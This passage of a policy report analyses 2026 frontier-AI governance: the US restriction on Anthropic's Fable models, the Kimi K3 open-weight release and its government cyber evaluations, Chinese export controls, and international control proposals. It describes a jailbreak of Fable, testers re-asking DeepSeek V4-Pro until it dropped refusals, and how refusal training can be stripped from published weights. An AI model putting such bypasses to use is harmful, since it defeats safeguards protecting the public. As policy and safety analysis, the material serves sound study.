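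Kessler told Congress that the executive order was the current framework. Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS can restrict their models if they ignore the order's process. Spencer Fane argues that this makes the voluntary system coercive in practice. The threat of restriction is at least a strong incentive to take part. But cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which had let the government test Fable before release and still received the letter three days afterwards.

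The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps in the review system. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

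The White House had still not published the finished framework for these reviews in September. Congress could settle whether BIS may control remote use of a model by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

Many of those involved, including Anthropic, want a statute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The five senators also asked for a public framework set out in law. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he told a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

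### Whether the order was a control on a capability

The order was capability-based in the sense that officials acted because of something they believed Fable could do, and computing power played no part in it. But Lutnick restricted two products by name and did not state which capabilities would require a licence, so the order did not apply to a competitor's model with the same ability.

The difference affects which models a control would cover. The table compares the order with two rules the department might have written, assuming that Anthropic's test results are correct.

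| Model | The June order | A rule covering the behaviour that Amazon reported | A rule covering hacking ability at the level of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5 | Covered | Covered, at least until the new classifier | Depends on how well its safeguards hold |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Kimi K2.7 | Not covered | Meets the definition, but comes from a Chinese company | Not covered |

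A rule based on the reported behaviour would have taken much of the industry's range off the market, including small and cheap models. A rule based on Mythos-level ability would have been closer to what the government seems to have feared, but officials would have had to show that the jailbreak exposed that level of ability in Fable, which Anthropic denies.

The terms on which the controls ended support the same conclusion. Anthropic put the same models back on sale after adding a classifier and making promises about how it would work with the government. The department had never asked it to remove the underlying hacking ability. That makes sense if the danger lies in what a user can actually get from the model. In that case, a capability threshold based on tests with the safeguards switched off would be incomplete, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score.

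Anthropic is drafting a scale for this missing part with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only one kind of task. Such a scale would have given Lutnick a reason to leave Fable on sale or, if CAISI's scores had been higher, a reason for the order that he could publish. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so a government that adopted it would need its own testers to score them. It would also have to decide how high a score justifies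 withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

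## Kimi K3: a strong model published for anyone to download

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The American order on Fable had taken effect within hours because Anthropic could switch the model off. Nobody could switch off K3 once its weights were on the internet, so other governments had at most eleven days to find out what it could do before then.

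### The model and its release

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, works with images as well as text, and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI's release page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), presents it as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class, designed for long programming tasks and office work. The Beijing Municipal Government also promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), which describes its general ability as close to that of the leading closed models.

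Moonshot released the weights on schedule. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company put them on Hugging Face on 27 July, with a technical report and some of its training software. The licence lets people modify the model and run it on their own machines. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about three and a half hours.

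### What two governments learned in a week

The government testing institutes in Britain (UK AISI) and the United States (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. It covers only hacking, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. CAISI had already tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and placed it below older American models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and programming.

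One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and tries to build an exploit for each. The benchmark measures how far it gets. The model has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and change memory that should be off limits, then redirect the program, and finally run any code it chooses, which would let an attacker hijack the target.

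The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The testers let the model into the network, and it has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking |
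| Flaws for which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average, for the best closed models |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 for GLM-5.2; step 28.5 for the best American models |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the strongest closed models |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing a single exploit because the score counts partial progress. Chrome is unusually well defended, so K3's failure to hijack it is weak evidence of how it would do against neglected software. The simulated network was much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it and gets it inside. They add that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately left a route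 open.

One success in ten is a rough estimate, but a low success rate offers little protection if attackers can easily try many targets. If K3 has a 10% chance against each network of this kind, an attacker who tries ten has a 65% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but ordinary customers cannot buy those versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so a criminal with a normal account may get more help from K3 than from a more capable closed model that refuses.

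The institutes also estimated K3's overall hacking ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. K3's estimate is much less certain than the other models' because it depends on ExploitBench alone. Zero successes on 41 targets also doesn't rule out some ability to hijack them, since a model that could hijack 7% of such targets would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

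K3 trails the leading models at hacking by more than its general reputation suggests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason, but the test results cannot confirm it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking covers two Chinese models released before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked for the closed model that each one matched and counted the months between their releases. The tests included 70 short tasks, such as breaking a code or taking a program apart to see how it works, and longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones.

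| Open-weight model | On short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Falls short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

From these results, UK AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate applies to the best open model rather than all of them, since V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack. UK AISI has fewer long simulations than short tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to get the best performance from them.

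The lag may change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the institute does not claim to know when open models will match them. If the lag stays the same, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. In July, K3 was still well short of the best closed models.

Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at about four months. Neither figure can be applied to biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. The lag in biology could be longer. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of hacking attempts because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, but laboratory work can't be checked that quickly. Developers may also exclude dangerous biology from their training data. The lag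 could instead be shorter if novices mostly need general scientific knowledge that open models already have.

### Why publication ends control

UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, improve safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, the testers simply asked again until it agreed, without having to reverse that training.

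Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but not the copies that other people have made. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Transpacifica, a newsletter by Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, concludes that withdrawing a published model has no practical effect. If, on 28 July, the Chinese government had sent Moonshot an order like the Fable order, people who already had the weights could have kept using them.

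Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to test. Any government can download them, train away the refusals and experiment for as long as it likes without the developer knowing. UK AISI planned to run its full set of tests on K3 once the weights were published. But by then it is too late to withhold any capability the tests reveal. Testing is most useful before publication, when outsiders depend on whatever access the developer gives them.

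K3's size limits who can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, less than half the size of K3's file. The person with eight chips in a basement therefore could not run K3 at a useful speed, but could still rent a larger system or wait for a smaller model with the same abilities.

### The case for publishing

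Companies that use an open-weight model can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models also cost less to run, which saves attackers as much money as everyone else. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its long simulated attacks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models.

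Countries without a leading AI developer have another reason to want published models. No foreign government can switch off a file they already hold. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to them, since a government can block a hosting service as easily as a closed model. They estimate that the necessary computers would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. They also warn that users can't be sure where an open model's abilities came from, and that the country that produced it may not share its next models.

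On 24 July, a coalition of security companies and other technology organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. It added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. American models' refusal to help Hugging Face investigate its July break-in supports the coalition's argument.

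These are strong arguments for having good open models, but they don't show that every model should be open. A hospital that wants to sort its records privately doesn't need a model that can hijack a browser. Defenders could get the most dangerous abilities through vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, though that leaves them dependent on the developer and its government. Publishing too soon is also harder to correct than waiting too long, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

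Supporters of publication can reply that K3 added little to what was already available, since GLM-5.2 was free to download and only somewhat weaker. That is a reasonable defence of K3, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so the same argument would justify publishing any capability that developers reached in small steps.

### What other governments can do

A government that objects to a foreign open-weight model can restrict who offers it as a service. Because few customers own 64 AI chips, most people will use the largest open models through a cloud company, which can check identities, keep records and limit how much each customer uses. The Little Tech Association proposed safeguards of this kind in a letter dated 22 July, written on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter was a response to reports that the United States was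 considering limiting access to Chinese open-weight models.

The association wanted rules to depend on a model's capability, its users and how they run it, rather than on whether it has been published. It accepted stricter requirements for government and critical infrastructure when a company in a rival country still operates or controls the model, but saw no need for them when an American company runs a downloaded copy with no foreign access to its data. That distinction makes sense for preventing spying or a sudden loss of service. It doesn't help with hacking, because hackers can use a copy of K3 on an American server just as well as one in Beijing.

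Both groups have money at stake. Many start-ups build their products on open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with these models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

Checks on hosting would probably stop some careless criminals, but they would do little against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre, or against anyone who rents from a company in a country without such rules. The checks will also become less useful as smaller models reach K3's level and people can run them on their own machines. An outright ban would be worse for defence, since law-abiding American companies would lose a tool that attackers would still have.

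A government can also make its own networks harder to attack. K3 got through a network with weak defences. Fixing basic problems such as default passwords helps against every model, but it doesn't protect against biological weapons, which need the separate defences that Toner lists.

Neither approach prevents the next model from being released. To stop a release, a foreign government has to persuade the developer or the government with authority over the developer.

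### What China says and does about open models

By July 2026, the Chinese government had not used its legal power to limit open releases. Webster took this to mean that officials did not yet consider the security risks serious enough to justify limits. But Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which summarises a Reuters report, describes meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence. Two sources also said Chinese officials feared the United States would use Claude Mythos to find software flaws and target Chinese interests.

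Moonshot released K3 about a week after that report. The next day, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", as quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi called for "security and controllability" as well as praising open source, and thinks the government had not decided how to balance the two. Some listeners, however, took the praise as a final decision in favour of publishing weights.

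On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Besides the ban on some technology for generating malicious code, the draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

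- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the draft as narrower, applying only to models also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety.

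K3 is large enough to meet the second condition. No Chinese model had met the first by 20 October, and the largest training runs among them had used about 2×10²⁵ operations. One reason is a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens would take about 9×10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold.

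The parameter count therefore does more to bring Chinese models under control, but a developer can easily avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion. It also doesn't measure danger. The top-ten condition targets the frontier, as Australia's planned rules do, and has the same drawback.

The draft would still let companies publish weights. Open-source releases would qualify for an automatic licence, which allows an export as soon as the company files for it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public would be exempt, as would access through an API, a website or an app. Installing a covered model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export and could need an ordinary licence. As under the American rule of 2025, a company could find it easier to publish its weights than to supply them to a single foreign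 customer.

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out, while the public had until 15 November to comment. A week later, Chinese state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). This suggests that officials mainly wanted to know what companies were exporting. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have a reason to release their largest models before the final rules arrive.

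The commerce ministry gives security as its main reason for the controls. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that non-state actors could use the technology against critical infrastructure and government systems, threatening both China and "the shared security of humanity". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that rival powers would share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. The statement is some evidence that they were right, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. The automatic licence for open releases fits that reading better, since terrorists can download whatever a company publishes.

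China also gains influence from countries that depend on its models. The ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the new cooperation organisation. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian companies cannot tell whether future Chinese models will be as easy to obtain as current ones. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but has not yet done so.

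If the draft becomes law, officials could hold back a future model by ending automatic licences for open releases. They might do so to protect China itself, for example if attackers used a Chinese model against Chinese companies, a possibility Woodward and Rogoyski mention. A foreign government that wanted them to act sooner would have to convince them before the weights were published. In K3's case, it would have had four days to do so after the British and American test results.

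## International bodies and the 2026 US–China talks

When British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3, no agreement required the Chinese government to consider those results or Moonshot to wait for them. For a limit on dangerous capabilities to hold in more than one country, governments have to agree on the limit, who tests for it and what happens to a country that ignores it. One proposal is a new agency backed by a treaty, and another option is a looser group of supplier countries. The United States and China have begun a dialogue and a line for reporting incidents, which are much smaller steps.

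### An atomic agency and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

In 2024, Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would write safety and security standards for frontier models, check that members follow them, and help members use AI for peaceful purposes. The plan also includes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would give countries a reason to accept the checks.

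The agreement follows Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. To comply, a government would make its developers report large training runs in advance, protect their weights and let independent testers examine new models. In time, it might also have to let the agency's inspectors into data centres.

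If Saudi Arabia wanted a data centre big enough to train frontier models, it would pass these rules, the agency would monitor how it enforced them, and the chip-making countries would supply the chips. If the Saudi government later allowed a secret training run, deliveries would stop. The installed chips would keep working, but Belfield expects chips to fall behind the newest generation within years or even months. Deliveries could resume if the country complied again.

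Only a few countries have to join for this to work. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as home to the companies that dominate the supply chain. These countries would have a reason to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. Other countries would join to keep buying chips. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and American fears of espionage. An agency without China could still make its members' rules consistent, but it would have had no authority over Kimi K3.

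The plan starts with tests by national institutes and builds up to inspections. The IAEA also expanded in stages. Its early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments did not agree on its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. That may be too slow for AI. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the slowest rate estimated earlier, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in thirteen years.

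The testers would measure capabilities, but most of the plan still depends on hardware. Which models they examine would depend on training compute, and the main penalty for a country that broke the rules would be losing access to chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power. Better algorithms have already done this for any fixed capability, but not for frontier models, because developers keep spending more on them. The plan is therefore much better at governing the newest models than at keeping an older dangerous ability from terrorists.

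The penalty has also become less reliable since 2024. Belfield expected American chip controls to continue because both parties supported them, but the government has since allowed sales of H200 chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, it still has reason to want Nvidia's best chips, but threatening to withhold the H200 would achieve little.

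Trump has also said he will penalise American companies that build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If he does, a country that follows the agency's rules could still buy chips, but it might lose the American companies that know how to run them at scale.

A capability-based version of the bargain would offer access to closed models instead of chips. Members would guarantee each other access to their best models, as long as each kept the agreed safeguards, and would deny it to everyone else. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that a government can cut off access within hours. A guarantee would also address allied countries' complaint that Washington can withdraw access without warning. But the offer is attractive only while closed models are much better than those anyone can download.

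Belfield contrasts his agency with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. That body would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, while Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. Certifying countries is less intrusive, so China or the United States might accept it more easily. But it requires trusting each government to report honestly on its own companies, even when the government depends on them for military or economic advantage.

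### A supplier group and the San Francisco Declaration

A supplier group would require less of its members than a treaty. Governments whose companies build the most capable models would keep a common list of items that need a licence, on the model of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the US government refused to let a developer install a model at a company in a third country, it would tell the other members so that they would know not to supply an equivalent. The group would need no inspectors, and governments could set it up without parliamentary ratification.

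The United States and China have already written similar entries for such a list. The American rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Chinese draft of October 2026 uses the same threshold in one of its three conditions. But the American rule exempted published weights, and the Chinese draft would license open releases automatically, so a common list copied from either would hardly have delayed K3.

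Deciding who should belong is also hard. A group without China would leave out the developers of many of the strongest open-weight models. If China joined and the group decided by consensus, it would have the same veto that Russia has in the Wassenaar Arrangement. China would also have little reason to help enforce American refusals while the United States restricts China's chip supply.

For now, the United States has chosen a group without China. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that it and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, according to VOA (2026). The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

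The declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge, along with their components and inputs. The signatories promise to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology whose loss would be a significant risk to national security.

"Software" and "knowledge" are broad enough to cover model weights and research ideas. A test based on national security risk also depends on what a technology could do, so it is closer in principle to a capability-based control than a chip rule is. But VOA reports no list of dangerous capabilities or method of measuring them, and ten governments could easily disagree about which risks are significant. The promise also concerns theft and smuggling, and a company that publishes its own model is doing neither.

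The choice of partners suggests that the declaration is mainly about supply chains. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the five places on which Belfield's chip agreement depends, did not sign. Five of the nine partners, including India and Qatar, were not on the 2025 rule's list of trusted destinations for American model weights. Signing did not bring easy access to chips either, since the next day the Commerce Department released the rule that extended licence requirements to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, though with exceptions.

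Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that everyone should benefit from AI. She objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" and to ideological divisions between countries, in VOA's paraphrase. China's complaint is fair, because such a group can protect its members' commercial lead as well as their security. But China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

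| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | A supplier group for AI models | The San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Chip-producing countries first, then countries that want chips | Countries whose companies build leading models | The United States and nine partners |
| What they promise | To regulate frontier training and accept outside monitoring | To license listed items and respect each other's refusals | To cooperate against theft and smuggling |
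| What they get | Advanced chips and help with using AI | Some assurance that competitors face the same limits | Cooperation on supply chains |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | Loss of chip deliveries | Pressure from other members | None that VOA reports |

### Safety institutes and the UN panel

Governments can agree on how to test models before they agree on what to do with the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together testing bodies from ten countries and the European Union, first met in November 2024. Belfield says its members could, among other things, run joint tests, exchange staff and divide up the work, so that one institute specialises in biology while another studies how models work internally. If the members agreed on how to test a model's hacking ability and their national regulators adopted that method, they would have an international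 standard without a treaty.

The joint British and American test of K3 shows what two institutes can do in a week. But neither could require Moonshot to provide better access or postpone the release. Belfield names no Chinese member among the network's founders, though China had committed to establishing its own institute.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments said they would work together to identify thresholds of severe risk and define the model capabilities that could pose it. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Two years later, Khan noted in her commentary on OpenAI's proposals that there were still no agreed methods for evaluating the abilities that matter most. Negotiating a limit on hacking ability is difficult when two institutes might score the same model differently.

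The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. Like the UN's climate panel, it could give poorer countries and AI powers a common account of the research. That would help most in biology, where the evidence on uplift is thin and governments can easily choose the studies that suit them. The panel cannot inspect a company or restrict a model, and its yearly reports will often come too late to inform decisions about specific releases.

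### The case against the nuclear model

Academics, companies, the Pope and the UN secretary-general helped popularise the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023. Critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself had failed.

Belfield answers the first criticism by saying that tests will supply the missing evidence, and to some extent they have. By 2026, British and American institutes had measured how far several models could get through a simulated attack, and the US and Chinese governments were both talking about safety risks. But the two governments still disagree about how large the danger is. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

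On the second criticism, Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes physical resources. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants. A project of that size would be hard to hide. But the finished model fits on a few hard drives, and someone could publish or steal it even if the project that trained it followed every rule. Monitoring training runs is therefore useful for anticipating new models but much less useful for controlling them once they are trained.

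Belfield rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed. He says most assessments regard it as remarkably successful, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb. That added one nuclear power, whereas a country that lets a company publish a dangerous AI model gives everyone access to it. An AI regime would therefore need a better record than the nuclear one to achieve the same result.

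Another difference is that governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build nearly all frontier AI models. A treaty binds governments, so each would have to control its own companies. Belfield replies that only five to ten companies matter at the frontier, and that international bodies already monitor commercial industries. The IAEA, for instance, inspects civilian nuclear power plants. This is a good answer for governments that have the necessary laws, but in late 2026 the US government could not have promised that every American developer would submit to testing, because its testing system was voluntary.

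AI models also have many more uses than enriched uranium. The IAEA can distinguish reactor fuel, which usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, from bomb-grade material, which contains around 90%. No comparable measurement distinguishes a model that helps design vaccines from one that helps design a pathogen, and the same model may do both. Belfield responds that his agency, like the IAEA, would promote peaceful uses as well as prevent harmful ones. This would make the agency more attractive to join, but its testers would still have to decide when a useful ability becomes too dangerous.

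The political objection may be harder to overcome. Belfield admits that his chip agreement, like the NPT, could seem to divide countries arrogantly and unfairly into haves and have-nots, and that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He wants to limit the burden by covering only the most advanced chips, about 1 in 400,000 of those made. Countries could also regain access by complying, whereas the NPT gives India no way to become a recognised nuclear power.

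His plan is fairer than the NPT in another respect, because the countries with the best models would have to accept the strictest checks, though they would still own the models. France's AI commission suggested ways to share the benefits, including a €500 million fund and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. That fund is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield thinks the largest training projects will cost. A country that cannot afford a frontier model might prefer a free Chinese model to a vote in an agency.

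Belfield also proposes a way to deal with private developers that goes well beyond an inspection agency. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, at a few heavily secured sites. That would leave fewer companies to watch and give allies a share of the results. But it would also look to China like a rival bloc racing for the most powerful models, and agreements with adversaries come last in his plan.

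### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first round had taken place by late September. Bessent, who led the American preparations, said officials had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

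After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | The White House text | The Chinese government's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
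| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

American documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) use "AI".

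The difference could matter in an agreement, though it is harmless in a press release. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the bill from Sanders and Casar uses it in roughly that sense. If an agreement required each side to report "SI incidents", an official might argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not count. Negotiators would need a definition that meant the same in both languages.

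Neither text gives much detail about how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Arab48 adds that the document did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told AP that the focus on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability last. His reading is plausible, because a channel that depends on two presidents liking each other may not survive the next election or dispute.

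### The Shenzhen meeting

The week before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced AI systems. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters other talks would deal with possible misuse, according to VOA. They also said communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, was not yet operational.

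These talks on misuse and the September discussion of non-state cyberattacks are the closest the two governments are known to have come to discussing how to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that rivals would share this concern, and the topics fit that prediction, but neither government has promised the other to hold back a model, check customers or delay publishing weights.

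Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions and leaves unclear whether the meeting counted as the round of the AI dialogue planned for November.

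The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a rule for military AI. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision is different from one that covers only major actions. Suppose a ship's defence system uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles and has to fire faster than a sailor can react. The first rule would require a human to take part in each shot, while the second might exempt the system and cover only actions such as ordering an attack on another country's fleet. Bessent later used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

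The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also leaves open what "involved" means. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved, but may have no real chance to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits on which decisions must stay with people.

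The military rule concerns what the two armed forces do with AI, so it belongs more to arms control than to nonproliferation. Even a well-written version would not cover which models terrorists or companies may hold.

### Trump on global rules

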